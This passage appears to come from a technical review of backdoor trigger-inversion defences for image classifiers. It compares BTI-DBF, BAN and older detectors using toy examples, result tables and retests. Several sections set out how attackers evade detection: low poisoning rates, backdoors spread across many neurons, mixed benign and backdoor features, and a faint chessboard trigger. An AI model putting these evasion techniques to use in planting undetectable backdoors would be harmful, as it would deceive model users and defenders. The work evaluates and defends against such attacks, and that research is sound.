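The mask (1, 1, 0) keeps the benign features and leaves out the backdoor unit. From the kept features of image A, the head computes logits of 4 and 0, which gives a loss of 0.02. From the left-out features, (0, 0, 0.2), it computes logits of 0 and 0.6, so it predicts class 2. This prediction is wrong for image A, with a loss of 1.04, and right for image B, with a loss of 0.44. The mask (1, 1, 1) keeps every feature, so the left-out features are all zero and the head gives both classes equal probability, with a loss of 0.69 for each image.

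| Mask | Loss from kept features (A, B) | Loss from left-out features (A, B) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.02, 0.02 | 1.04, 0.44 | −1.44 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.03, 0.01 | 0.69, 0.69 | −1.34 |

Minimising the objective favours the mask that separates the backdoor unit, since no other mask scores lower in this example. Almost all of the difference in score comes from the left-out features. Giving class 2 the higher probability raises the loss on image A by more than it lowers the loss on image B, so the total loss is 1.48, compared with 1.39 when both classes are equally likely. The margin is small because the backdoor unit is barely active on clean images.

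With the mask (1, 1, 0), the generator's score for an image is the distance that a1 and a2 move, minus the distance that a3 moves. Suppose a small change to the image can raise a3 from 0.2 to 2 without affecting a1 or a2. This change scores −1.8. Image A now has logits of 4 and 6, so the model assigns it to class 2. Image B has logits of 0 and 10 and stays in class 2. Class 2 is the target class, although neither part of the method used it as a goal.

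A different change could give image A a strong feature of class 2 by raising a2 from 0 to 2. The logits would be 4 and 4.6, so the model would again predict class 2, and a search based only on the prediction could accept this change as a trigger. BTI-DBF gives the change a score of +2 because it is in a benign feature, and the generator learns to avoid it. This is meant to keep features such as an aeroplane's wing or a junco's beak out of the recovered trigger.

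Moving a3 in either direction improves the generator's objective. But in a network such as ResNet-18, the final features can't be negative. A unit at 0.2 can fall by at most 0.2, so a large change has to be an increase, and increasing a3 activates the backdoor.

If the search had returned the mask (1, 1, 1) instead, the generator would be penalized for every change in the features. It would do best by returning the image unchanged, so it would recover no trigger.

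### What the method assumes

The example works because the backdoor unit is separate from the benign features, leaves a trace on clean images and responds to a small change in the input. Real models may not meet all of these conditions.

#### The backdoor features are separable

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies to some extent on the model keeping benign and backdoor behaviour separate. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) expresses this assumption in terms of the loss on the correct label, which should be low for benign features and higher for backdoor features.

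The separation can fail if the backdoor unit also responds to ordinary images. Suppose that in the toy model it responds to ordinary images of class 2, so that a3 is 1 instead of 0.2 on image B. The unit then helps the model classify that image correctly. The separating mask scores −1.05 and the all-ones mask scores −1.35, so the search would choose the all-ones mask and treat the backdoor unit as benign.

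Some evidence suggests that ordinary attacks produce separate features. Wang, Mei and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of CIFAR-10 models with six kinds of backdoor, and selected the 3% of neurons most important for the backdoor. Most triggered images had similar values on these neurons, while clean images did not. But the researchers used real triggered images to find the neurons, which a defender can't do, so the result isn't evidence that clean images are enough to find backdoor features.

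An attacker can also train a model to mix benign and backdoor features. When Wang, Mei and colleagues did this with a BadNets attack, FeatureRE's detection accuracy dropped from 98% to 65%. The BA also fell from 94.34% to 87.36%, and the ASR from 99.98% to 93.67%. They argue that mixing the features necessarily harms either the model or the backdoor. One attack is not enough to establish that, but it suggests that hiding from this kind of defence has drawbacks for the attacker.

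Xu and colleagues designed an attack against their own mask objective. They fine-tuned a backdoored model so that it could also classify clean images correctly from the features outside the mask, the opposite of what the second loss optimizes for. Repairs based on BTI-DBF still worked on this model. Xu and colleagues speculate that disguising features this way is hard, and that repeating the inversion several times as the model changed also helped the repairs.

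A reviewer also suggested that the features may not separate when the model is compact or the trigger covers the whole image. Xu and colleagues replied that a wide trigger need not be a problem because their method separates features rather than pixels, and they reported successful repairs for a chessboard pattern spread over the image. However, *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that another trigger of this general kind defeated the method. The predictions on the altered images were spread almost evenly over the classes, and no target emerged.

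Using one fixed mask for all images is a further restriction. Xu, Liu and colleagues, who borrow the idea for their own detector, note that such a mask does not always match the benign and backdoor features.

#### The backdoor leaves a trace on clean images

BTI-DBF learns the mask from clean images alone, so it can learn about a backdoor feature only if that feature is at least slightly active on them. If a3 were exactly 0 on both images in the example, the masks (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) would both score −1.35, and BTI-DBF would have no basis for choosing between them.

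In that case the result depends on the initial weights, because an activation that is always 0 affects neither loss and its weight never changes. The published algorithm starts every weight at 0, so it would correctly leave a silent backdoor unit outside the mask, but it would also leave out every other unit that is silent on the clean images. The generator could then change all of these units, including any unrelated to the backdoor.

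#### The trigger changes the input only a little

The limit τ reflects that attackers usually want to keep a trigger inconspicuous. One reviewer noted that existing inversion methods assume backdoor features are small and fairly fixed, whereas the benign features of a class such as "horse" could form many clusters and leave the search without a clear direction. Xu and colleagues replied that their method does not depend on backdoor features being small and fixed, but does assume a small distance between a triggered image and its original. They consider this realistic even for visible triggers such as the BadNets patch, because these change only a few pixels.

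The argument is weaker for triggers that change every pixel. *REFINE* (2025), which proposes a defence that doesn't use inversion, compares the triggers BTI-DBF recovers with the planted ones. The two match closely for BadNets but are very different for Blended.

A small change that leaves the benign features alone is not necessarily the planted trigger. The generator would avoid a universal adversarial perturbation that adds features of another class, because it would move the benign features. But a perturbation could also act through features that are outside the mask and unrelated to the backdoor. The objective does not distinguish such a perturbation from a trigger, so the method depends on the backdoor being the easiest way to move the features outside the mask far with a small change to the image.

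## How close do the recovered triggers come to the real ones?

Xu and colleagues tested whether BTI-DBF recovers planted triggers by running it on models they had poisoned themselves, so they knew the real trigger and the target class. They ran five other inversion methods on the same attacks. BTI-DBF identified the target class almost every time, but it did much worse when Yang and colleagues later retested it on backdoors made with as few poisoned images as possible.

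### Feature distance and detection success rate

Feature distance measures how far a recovered triggered image is from the real one inside the model. If T(x) is a clean image x with the attacker's trigger, and G(x) is the same image with the recovered trigger, the distance is

‖g(G(x)) − g(T(x))‖

where g is the feature extractor. A lower value is better. Xu and colleagues do not report how far triggered images are from clean ones, so a distance of 7.81, for example, could be large or small. The figures are only useful for comparing methods on the same attack and dataset.

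The detection success rate is the share of 50 trials in which a method identifies the target class. The trials are five runs on each of ten models with different target classes, so a method that always fails on one model loses ten percentage points. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues count any rate below 50% as a failure.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The five rival methods are Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE, Unicorn, Pixel and THTP. Pixel optimises a trigger without Neural Cleanse's separate mask, and THTP looks for a diverse set of candidate triggers. The table gives the feature distance for each attack, with the detection success rate in brackets.

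| Attack | BTI-DBF | Unicorn | FeatureRE | THTP | Pixel | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7.81 (100%) | 18.34 (100%) | 22.52 (82%) | 24.51 (100%) | 71.12 (100%) | 8.20 (100%) |
| Blended | 1.79 (100%) | 2.19 (96%) | 33.10 (92%) | 5.39 (96%) | 3.24 (100%) | 6.49 (100%) |
| Label-consistent | 0.09 (100%) | 0.37 (100%) | 0.24 (88%) | 0.11 (94%) | 0.14 (100%) | 0.09 (100%) |
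| WaNet | 0.15 (100%) | 0.50 (86%) | 0.85 (18%) | 0.31 (28%) | 0.36 (16%) | 0.41 (16%) |
| IAD | 0.03 (100%) | 0.09 (18%) | 0.13 (22%) | 0.09 (24%) | 0.10 (16%) | 0.09 (18%) |
| BppAttack | 6.38 (98%) | 12.38 (34%) | 11.79 (16%) | 12.24 (18%) | 12.31 (22%) | 11.75 (16%) |

BadNets, Blended and the label-consistent attack all add a fixed pattern to the image, and every method identified their target class in at least 82% of trials. BTI-DBF has little advantage on these attacks. Its feature distance for BadNets is slightly smaller than that of Neural Cleanse, the oldest method in the comparison, and the two tie on the label-consistent attack.

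The other three attacks, WaNet, IAD and BppAttack, change each image differently. BTI-DBF identified the attack's target class in at least 98% of trials, while the competing methods did so in 16% to 34%, apart from Unicorn on WaNet. BTI-DBF's feature distance was also roughly half that of the best competing method for WaNet and BppAttack, and one-third for IAD.

Some of the rival methods may have done badly because of their settings. One reviewer asked for the results to be checked because Unicorn's rates were much lower than in its original paper. In *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)*, Xu and colleagues reply that the Unicorn paper does not use this measure. That makes the figures hard to compare, but it doesn't show that Unicorn was working properly. The tests used the default settings for both Unicorn and FeatureRE. Xu, Liu and colleagues, who developed BAN, later had to change both methods'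 defaults in their own experiments. With its defaults, Unicorn had flagged every model as backdoored, including the clean ones.

### Other datasets, networks and running time

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 classes from ImageNet and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, but left out the label-consistent attack. BTI-DBF identified the target class in 94% to 100% of trials on both datasets. Against WaNet, IAD and BppAttack, the other methods scored at most 36% on the traffic signs and 42% on ImageNet. BTI-DBF did worse than all the other methods only against BadNets on the traffic signs, where it scored 94% and they each scored 100%.

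BTI-DBF's lead in feature distance is less consistent. On the ImageNet subset, at least one rival came closer to the real trigger for three of the five attacks:

- For BadNets, Pixel had a distance of 0.07, against 0.24 for BTI-DBF.
- For Blended, Pixel had 0.15 and THTP 0.28, against 0.33.
- For IAD, Unicorn had 0.27, against 0.29.

On the traffic signs, THTP came closer for BppAttack, with 1.06 against 1.64.

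These tests all used ResNet-18. With three other networks on CIFAR-10, including a vision transformer, BTI-DBF's detection success rate stayed between 88% and 100%.

BTI-DBF took about a minute on CIFAR-10, less than a third of the time taken by Pixel, the next fastest method, and less than a twentieth of Unicorn's. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured a similar time on their own hardware, 77 seconds, but about 97 minutes on a 200-class ImageNet subset without pretraining. Avoiding a separate search for every class saves a lot of time, but a single run can still be slow on large images.

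### Why a small feature distance can mislead

Neural Cleanse had a feature distance of 0.09 for both IAD and the label-consistent attack, yet it identified the target class in 18% of trials for IAD and 100% for the label-consistent attack. On the traffic signs, FeatureRE identified the target class every time for BadNets, despite a distance of 304.06. Xu and colleagues noticed that some methods have small distances but identify the wrong target class, and they left the explanation to future work.

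One possible reason is that feature distance counts all features equally, while the classification head gives some of them much more influence. In the three-feature model from the worked example, the real trigger gives image A features (2, 0, 2) and logits of 4 and 6, so the model assigns it to class 2, the target class. Suppose one method returns the image unchanged, with features (2, 0, 0.2), and another raises the backdoor unit too far, giving (2, 0, 5).

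| Recovered image | Distance from the real triggered image | Logits | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, (2, 0, 0.2) | 1.8 | 4 and 0.6 | class 1 |
| Backdoor unit too high, (2, 0, 5) | 3 | 4 and 15 | class 2 |

The method that does nothing gets the better distance, even though only the other method activates the backdoor. A similar effect could explain the IAD results. If the real IAD trigger moves the features by only about 0.1, a method could get a distance of about 0.1 without changing the image.

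Neither measure shows whether the recovered trigger looks like the planted one. Xu and colleagues also published pictures of recovered triggers for BadNets, WaNet and IAD. They report that only BTI-DBF reliably reproduced the shapes, though sometimes in different colours. The pictures don't include Blended, for which *REFINE* found that BTI-DBF's trigger was very different from the planted one. Yet in the original CIFAR-10 tests, BTI-DBF had a perfect detection success rate on Blended and the smallest feature distance of any method. A recovered trigger can apparently do well on both measures without resembling the planted one.

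A closer match may still be useful. *Isolate Trigger* reports that more precise inversion goes with more accurate detection across six combinations of attack and dataset. But detection accuracy ranged only from 0.96 to 0.99, so there was little variation to explain.

### What the feature mask contributes

Xu and colleagues tested the mask's contribution by setting all of its weights to zero and training the generator as before. With m = 0, the part of the objective that protects the benign features disappears, and the generator minimises

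−Σ ‖g(x) − g(G(x))‖

subject to the same limit on the change to the image. This makes it an untargeted adversarial generator, which looks for whatever small change moves the features furthest, whether or not that change has anything to do with the backdoor.

| Attack | Success rate without the mask | Success rate with the mask | Distance without the mask | Distance with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
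| BadNets | 68% | 100% | 8.33 | 7.81 |
| Label-consistent | 58% | 100% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| BppAttack | 44% | 98% | 10.34 | 6.38 |
| Blended | 42% | 100% | 1.53 | 1.79 |
| WaNet | 24% | 100% | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| IAD | 22% | 100% | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Even without the mask, the generator identified the BadNets target far more often than the 10% expected from guessing. This fits the earlier finding that universal adversarial perturbations tend to follow the shortcut created by a small patch trigger. WaNet and IAD seem to create no such easy shortcut, so the mask makes the most difference for those two attacks.

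For Blended, the mask raised the success rate from 42% to 100% but slightly increased the feature distance. A defender comparing the two versions by distance alone would have chosen the one without the mask, which usually identifies the wrong class.

The results show that BTI-DBF works much better when it protects some of the features, but not that the mask selects the benign ones. Xu and colleagues compared the mask only with an empty one. Comparing it with a random mask that protects the same number of features would test the selection more directly.

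### How much the settings matter

BTI-DBF's results depend on the amount of clean data, the limit τ and the layer at which the defender splits the network. The choice of layer matters most for the attacks that change each image differently. For WaNet, Xu and colleagues found that the detection success rate rose from 20% at the 11th layer of ResNet-18 to 62% at the 13th and 100% at the 15th and 17th. For BppAttack, the rates at the same four layers were 26%, 78%, 44% and 98%. For Blended, the rate never fell below 90%.

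A defender can't repeat these checks on a suspect model, because calculating the detection success rate requires knowing the target class. They have to trust that settings chosen on known attacks will also work on an unknown one.

### A retest with as little poisoning as possible

Yang and colleagues used BTI-DBF as one of the baselines for their own detector. To make detection as hard as possible, they set each attack's poisoning rate to roughly the lowest at which its trigger still worked about 90% of the time. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, that was 0.1% of the training set, or 50 images. They trained ten backdoored models for each attack and ten clean models, and ran every detector five times on each model. BTI-DBF used its usual 5% of the training data.

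A trial counted as a success only if the detector raised an alarm and identified the right target class. On its own, BTI-DBF flagged every model as backdoored, so Yang and colleagues added a threshold for the share of altered images that the model assigns to the most frequently predicted class. They tried a lenient threshold of one divided by the number of classes, which is 10% for CIFAR-10, and a strict one of 100%.

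| CIFAR-10 attack | Poisoning rate in the retest | Original success rate | Retest, 10% threshold | Retest, 100% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.1% | 100% | 72% | 12% |
| WaNet | 5% | 100% | 34% | 20% |
| IAD | 5% | 100% | 32% | 32% |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| BppAttack | 1% | 98% | 6% | 0% |

BTI-DBF no longer had a clear lead over the older methods. Neural Cleanse succeeded in 90% of the BadNets trials with only ten clean images per class, and Unicorn succeeded in 56% of the WaNet trials, though both raised many false alarms. With the lenient threshold, BTI-DBF still had a perfect score on three attacks not in the table: a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, a change to a single pixel, and a small, partly transparent patch.

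Yang and colleagues also tested one-to-one attacks, in which the attacker poisons images from a single source class. With the lenient threshold, BTI-DBF succeeded in 84% of these trials for BadNets. The trigger also moved 54% of images from the other classes to the target. The researchers then made it more selective by stamping it on some images from those classes and leaving their labels correct. This reduced the share of other-class images moved to the target to 25%, and BTI-DBF's success rate to 60%. BTI-DBF infers the target from the most frequent prediction, so a trigger that works on fewer classes provides less evidence of the target.

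### False alarms on clean models

With the lenient threshold, BTI-DBF raised an alarm in every trial on the clean CIFAR-10 models, as expected, because the most frequent of ten predicted classes must account for at least 10% of the images. The strict threshold reduced false alarms to 60% of trials, but also reduced the success rate for BadNets from 72% to 12%.

In 60% of trials on clean models, the generator found a small change that made the model assign every image to the same class. On the traffic signs, this happened in every trial. No other threshold on the share of images assigned to one class would have given fewer false alarms, because 100% is already the highest possible value. The original tests could not reveal the problem because they measured target identification only on backdoored models.

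These changes behave like the universal perturbations and natural backdoors in ordinary models. *REFINE*, which shares several authors with the BTI-DBF paper, warns that inversion methods often return "pseudo-triggers" that exploit a model's vulnerability to adversarial changes. The retest's results on clean models suggest that protecting benign features does not prevent this.

False alarms were less common on a 40-class subset of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They occurred in 32% of trials with the lenient threshold and 18% with the strict one. But even with the lenient threshold, BTI-DBF succeeded in only 24% of the BadNets trials there and 12% of the WaNet trials.

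### Why the two sets of results differ

The new detection rule explains the false alarms and the drop in success between the two thresholds, but not why BTI-DBF did worse than in the original tests even with the lenient threshold. That threshold rejects almost nothing, so the 72% for BadNets is essentially a detection success rate and can be compared with the original 100%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the low poisoning rates, noting that the original BadNets result was at a 5% rate. They have some evidence from another detector, MMBD, which compares how strongly an input can make the model favour each class over the rest. When they raised the poisoning rate to 10%, MMBD's success rate rose from 30% to 78% for the label-consistent attack and from 0% to 66% for BppAttack. They didn't repeat this test with BTI-DBF, so the effect of the poisoning rate on BTI-DBF is unknown.

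A backdoor can be harder to find without being less effective. The BadNets trigger worked on more than 99% of images in both studies, and the label-consistent trigger on about 89%. Poisoning fewer images may leave weaker traces in the features but still teach the model the trigger.

The poisoning rate probably isn't the whole explanation. BTI-DBF had a perfect score on the chessboard and single-pixel attacks at a 0.5% rate, but scored only 34% on WaNet at 5%. Xu, Liu and colleagues also used a 5% rate for BadNets, and BTI-DBF flagged only 25% of those models. However, it flagged none of their clean CIFAR-10 models, so their detection rule must have been different.

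The models differed in other ways too. Yang and colleagues trained theirs for 100 epochs instead of 300, with a different optimiser, and used a variant of ResNet-18 for WaNet, IAD and BppAttack. Their WaNet trigger worked on 84% of images, compared with nearly 100% in the original study. Xu, Huang and colleagues have published their poisoned models and code, so other researchers can apply a new detection rule to the original backdoors. Measuring the effect of the poisoning rate would require new models that differ only in how many images the attacker altered.

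## When does the feature mask fail to separate the backdoor?

The mask search can fail by keeping every feature as benign, which leaves the generator nothing to build a trigger from. Xu, Liu and colleagues, who developed the detector BAN, found that the mask kept nearly every feature for BadNets and Blended, two of the oldest and simplest attacks.

### A mask with no limit on its size

Moving a useful feature into the mask improves both parts of the objective, and no term penalises the extra feature. Xu, Liu and colleagues therefore expect the search to keep adding features until the mask is all ones.

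This slightly overstates the problem. In the three-feature example, the mask that left out the backdoor unit a3 scored better on the objective because a3 pushed clean images towards the target class. Xu, Liu and colleagues allow for this in their appendix, where they say the mask will grow unless the backdoor features are extremely strong. Making a3 ten times less active on clean images, with nothing else changed, shows how much that strength matters.

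| a3 on clean images | Score of mask (1, 1, 0) | Score of mask (1, 1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.439 | −1.343 | 0.095 |
| 0.02 | −1.351 | −1.350 | 0.001 |

The correct mask still has the lower score, but the difference is about a hundred times smaller. For a weak unit, this difference grows roughly with the square of the unit's effect on the logits. A difference of 0.001 is unlikely to guide a search over thousands of weights, because chance differences between the clean images could easily outweigh it. Yet the trigger still raises a3 to 2 and changes the prediction, so it is as effective as before.

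Xu, Liu and colleagues measured the size of the masks for five attacks on CIFAR-10, with and without a penalty on mask size. A mask's size is the sum of its 8,192 weights, each at most 1, so it can't exceed 8,192.

| Attack | Mask size, no penalty | Left-out loss, no penalty | Mask size, with penalty | Left-out loss, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8,054 | 2.17 | 2,259 | 0.26 |
| Blended | 8,118 | 2.22 | 2,085 | 0.20 |
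| WaNet | 7,703 | 2.39 | 7,401 | 2.34 |
| IAD | 7,895 | 2.25 | 7,899 | 2.25 |
| BppAttack | 7,260 | 2.78 | 7,148 | 2.80 |

Without the penalty, the mask kept 98% of the total weight for BadNets and 99% for Blended. A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, so a left-out loss near 2.30 can mean that the left-out features give the head almost no useful information. Xu, Liu and colleagues interpret the BadNets loss of 2.17 this way. Only BppAttack has a left-out loss well above 2.30, which means that its left-out features push the head toward wrong classes.

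### What a size penalty changes

To fix the problem, Xu, Liu and colleagues add λ|m| to the mask objective, where |m| is the size of the mask and λ is the weight given to it. They call the modified method BTI-DBF*. They trained 20 ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 for each attack and counted how many each method flagged as backdoored.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF with penalty | BAN |
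|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 25% | 90% | 100% |
| Blended | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| WaNet | 55% | 35% | 90% | 100% |
| IAD | 0% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| BppAttack | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On this network, the penalty greatly improved detection of BadNets, Blended and WaNet, and none of the four methods flagged any of the 20 clean models.

The 25% for BadNets isn't directly comparable with the 100% in the original tests. Xu and colleagues measured only how often BTI-DBF identified the target, while the retest required it to flag the model as backdoored. The models also differed:

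- The BadNets patch was 3 × 3 pixels instead of 2 × 2.
- The Blended trigger had a blend ratio of 0.2 instead of 0.1.
- Training used 90% of the training images and lasted 200 epochs instead of 300, with an initial learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

These differences may explain some of the gap between the two studies, but they can't explain the gain from the penalty, because both versions of BTI-DBF were tested against the same attacks with the same training settings.

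Mask size doesn't explain every result, however. The mask was larger for IAD than for WaNet, but the original BTI-DBF found 95% of the IAD models and only 35% of the WaNet models. Leaving out a few features can apparently be enough to find the backdoor if they include the right ones.

The penalty also doesn't separate the features cleanly. With the penalty, the BadNets mask had a loss of 0.21 on the kept features and 0.26 on the left-out features, so both groups classified clean images well. Many benign features must therefore have been left outside the mask. The penalty may help mainly by loosening the constraints on the generator enough for it to reach the backdoor, since in the original tests a generator with no protected features still found the BadNets target in 68% of trials.

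The result also depends heavily on λ. In a CIFAR-10 example, the mask size was 7,898 at λ = 0.7, but only 597 at 0.8 and 22 at 0.9. At 0.8, the kept features had a loss of 0.99 and the left-out features 0.23, so the left-out features now classified better. BAN uses λ = 0.75. A defender can choose λ by watching the mask size, without knowing whether the model has a backdoor, but the useful range seems narrow.

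The penalised version did worse outside this setting. It wrongly flagged 6 of 20 clean VGG16 models and 3 of 20 clean DenseNet-121 models. On Tiny ImageNet, the penalty raised detection of WaNet from 4 to 6 of 10 models but reduced detection of IAD from 9 to 8. On a 200-class ImageNet subset, it raised detection of WaNet from 6 to 9 of 10 models and eliminated three false alarms on ten clean models.

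### Prominent and weak backdoor features

Backdoor features are more prominent the more strongly the left-out features push clean images towards wrong classes. By this measure, WaNet, IAD and BppAttack have more prominent backdoor features than BadNets. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, which shares several authors with the BAN paper, suggests this may be because an attack that barely changes the pixels needs a stronger internal response to change the prediction than a visible patch does.

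Newer methods can do worse than older ones on older attacks. In the retest, Neural Cleanse found all 20 BadNets models, compared with 14 for FeatureRE and 18 for Unicorn. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch in the pixels, so it can find a BadNets trigger even when the trigger's internal features are weak. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra constraints in feature-space methods help them capture strong features but make them miss weak ones. FeatureRE and Unicorn ran with adjusted settings, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

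The poisoning rate also affects how prominent the features are. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained BadNets models at different rates and measured the loss from the left-out features. The loss was 0.17 at 1%, 0.35 at 5%, 2.43 at 20% and 4.27 at 50%. The trigger worked on more than 98% of images at every rate.

This supports Yang and colleagues' view that their detection rates were low because their poisoning rates were low. An attacker who poisons fewer images can keep almost all of the trigger's effect while leaving less evidence on clean images. Heavy poisoning also hurts the attacker by lowering the BA, which fell from 93.48% at the 1% rate to 77.83% at 50%.

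Weak features in this sense can still be easy to separate once the trigger is known. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* measures how much each channel k in a layer responds to the trigger by averaging

‖f_k(x) − f_k(T(x))‖

over clean images x, where f_k is the channel's output and T(x) is the image with the real trigger. In the backdoored models, some of the 512 channels examined responded far more than the rest. For each of ten attacks, switching off the channels above some threshold removed the backdoor and left accuracy on clean images high.

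A defender can't use this measurement because it requires the real trigger. But it suggests that when BTI-DBF fails on an ordinary attack, the backdoor features may well be separate from the benign ones. The clean images don't provide enough evidence for the search to separate them.

### Using noise to make the backdoor visible

BAN tries to create that missing evidence by perturbing the model's weights. The idea is that perturbing a benign neuron causes errors spread over many classes, while perturbing a backdoor neuron causes errors skewed towards the target class.

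The method has three steps:

1. Multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and choose the values of δ and ξ that maximise the loss on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the limit on this noise is 0.3, and the search takes 30 steps.
2. Learn a feature mask with the size penalty.
3. Run clean images through the noisy model, keep only the features outside the mask, and check whether the predictions concentrate on one class.

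Xu, Liu and colleagues added the mask because results with noise alone varied from run to run. In a test with the mask on a small fully connected network, a clean model assigned 419 of 5,000 images to the target class and a BadNets model assigned 3,607. The BadNets model's kept and left-out features had similar losses, 2.03 and 2.34, so BAN does not seem to need a sharp separation.

Across three networks on CIFAR-10, BAN flagged at least 17 of 20 models for every attack and none of the 60 clean models. It also flagged every backdoored model on traffic signs, Tiny ImageNet and the ImageNet subset. For the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, which is closer to the low-evidence cases, it detected 18 of 20 models. BAN was also faster than BTI-DBF, taking 56 seconds on CIFAR-10 and about 19 minutes on the ImageNet subset.

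These are strong results, but they come from BAN's developers, who also chose the settings for the competing methods. BAN needed only 1% of the training set for detection, but the noise limit had to be lower on datasets with larger images. BAN can show that a model has a backdoor and suggest the target class, but unlike BTI-DBF, it doesn't produce a trigger, so its repair method fine-tunes the model under neuron noise instead.

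### Attacks that blur the separation

The failures so far involve attackers who weren't trying to defeat the mask. An attacker who knows about the mask can try to make the model's internal features for triggered images more similar to those for ordinary images.

#### Adap-Blended

Adap-Blended is a version of the Blended attack designed to reduce this internal difference. The attacker uses varying parts of the trigger during training and the whole trigger afterwards. The attacker also leaves the correct labels on some training images that contain the trigger, so the model can't learn that the trigger always indicates the target class.

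Xu and colleagues tested two defences based on BTI-DBF against this attack. One unlearns the recovered trigger, and the other trains a second generator to remove triggers from images before the model classifies them. Unlearning reduced the ASR from 81.46% to 1.85%, and cleaning the images reduced it to 4.84%. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* reports that BTI-DBF's unlearning reduced the ASR of a similar attack from 99.67% to 7.09%, while plain fine-tuning on clean images reduced it only to 98.73%.

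BTI-DBF did worse against *Adaptive-Patch*, a related patch-based attack. *REFINE* reports that the defence's image cleaning left the ASR at 45.99% on CIFAR-10 and 93.35% on a 50-class ImageNet subset. The evasion technique may not be the main cause, because the same defence left the ordinary Blended attack with an ASR of 61.52% on CIFAR-10. Still, the result shows that success against Adap-Blended doesn't extend to every attack designed to blur the features.

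#### Adaptive BadNets

Xu and colleagues used Adaptive BadNets to attack their own mask objective. Its attack success rate was 99.98% before the defence, 5.32% after image cleaning and 0.78% after unlearning.

This is a fairly weak adaptive test. The attacker computes the mask once and then fine-tunes the model so that the features the mask leaves out also classify clean images correctly. But fine-tuning changes the model, and the defender computes a new mask afterwards. The defences also repeat the inversion five times as they run. A stronger attacker would update the mask throughout training, so that the features remained mixed under whatever mask the defender found.

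Two other tests address the overlap more directly, though neither attack was designed to defeat BTI-DBF. A composite attack builds its trigger from benign features of existing classes. Unlearning reduced its ASR from 97.10% to 1.88%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the mask's ability to treat a feature as partly benign. They also tested an attack that uses everyday objects as triggers, on a dataset of faces with and without glasses. Unlearning reduced the ASR from 99.96% to 2.86%, but the BA fell from 82.53% to 73.92%. The repair may have caused this larger loss by also damaging features the model needed.

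All of these results were measured after a repair or after the images were cleaned. Xu and colleagues don't report how often BTI-DBF identified the target class for the adaptive attacks, or how closely the recovered triggers matched the planted ones. The tests therefore provide evidence about the complete defences, but little about whether the mask separated the features.

#### SSDT

The source-specific and dynamic-trigger attack (SSDT) gives each image its own trigger, which works only on images from chosen source classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested it with only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as a source. Having a single source class creates a problem for BTI-DBF even if the generator reproduces the trigger perfectly. On a balanced set of images, the trigger would change at most a tenth of the predictions to the target class, so the target's share would rise only from about 10% to 20%.

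Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 20 SSDT models but 18 of the 20 models backdoored with Xu, Liu and colleagues' version of Adap-Blended. Their claim that BAN withstands both attacks while other methods fail is therefore too broad for Adap-Blended.

SSDT seems much easier to remove than to detect. According to *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, BTI-DBF's unlearning reduced SSDT's ASR from 90.30% to 1.40%, but plain fine-tuning reduced it to 0.70%. The successful repair therefore provides almost no evidence about the quality of the inversion.

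#### Attacks that leave little to find

The same work introduces Grond, an attack designed to avoid prominent backdoor neurons. Its trigger is a faint adversarial pattern that uses features of the target class. During training, the attacker repeatedly weakens the neurons that look most sensitive, so the backdoor spreads over many neurons instead of depending on a few. The attacker must control the training process to do this.

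At a 5% poisoning rate, Grond's trigger worked on 98.04% of images, but BTI-DBF flagged only 3 of 20 models. It flagged 5 models at a 1% rate and 3 at 0.5%, while FeatureRE and Unicorn flagged none at any of these rates. Unlike in the ordinary attacks, switching off the channels that responded most to the trigger also reduced accuracy on clean images, which suggests that Grond's backdoor features overlap with the benign ones. If the trigger acts partly through features of the target class, a mask that correctly protects those features would also stop the generator from recovering the trigger. The tests of Grond don't include BAN or the penalised version of BTI-DBF, so it is unclear whether either would do better.

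*Checkerboard* defeated BTI-DBF without any control over training. The attacker adds a faint pixel-level chessboard to a few images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. On CIFAR-10, altering 20 of the 50,000 training images gave an attack success rate of 95.72%. BTI-DBF's generator produced images that looked the same as the clean ones, and the method did not identify a target class.

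*Checkerboard* suggests that BTI-DBF failed because the trigger covers the whole image and overlaps with its content. But repairs based on BTI-DBF had worked against another chessboard pattern in tests by Xu and colleagues. Another possible explanation is that so few correctly labelled images leave a very weak trace. MMBD, a detector that works differently, also detected nothing unusual about the target class, which scored 5.03 while the other classes scored between 4.73 and 5.96.

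A collapsed mask would also produce these unchanged images. If the mask keeps every feature, the generator learns to copy its input, and the model assigns each copy to its original class. Measuring the mask size on these models and rerunning the inversion with a size penalty would show whether the mask collapsed.

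## Can the search avoid class features in other ways?

BTI-DBF protects benign features with a single mask for the whole model, and that mask can fail by keeping almost everything. Other methods address the confusion between triggers and class features at a different point. A defender can find a trigger with an ordinary scanner and then check what it consists of, or penalize class features during the search. A defender can also restrict the search to patterns that an image generator can produce, which is meant to exclude adversarial noise.

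### Checking the trigger after the search

EX-RAY, the 2021 add-on for scanners such as ABS, checks triggers after the search. It is based on the view that a backdoor makes the model predict the target class because of features that do not belong to that class, as *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) explains. On this view, a trigger is natural if it works through the features that normally distinguish the target class.

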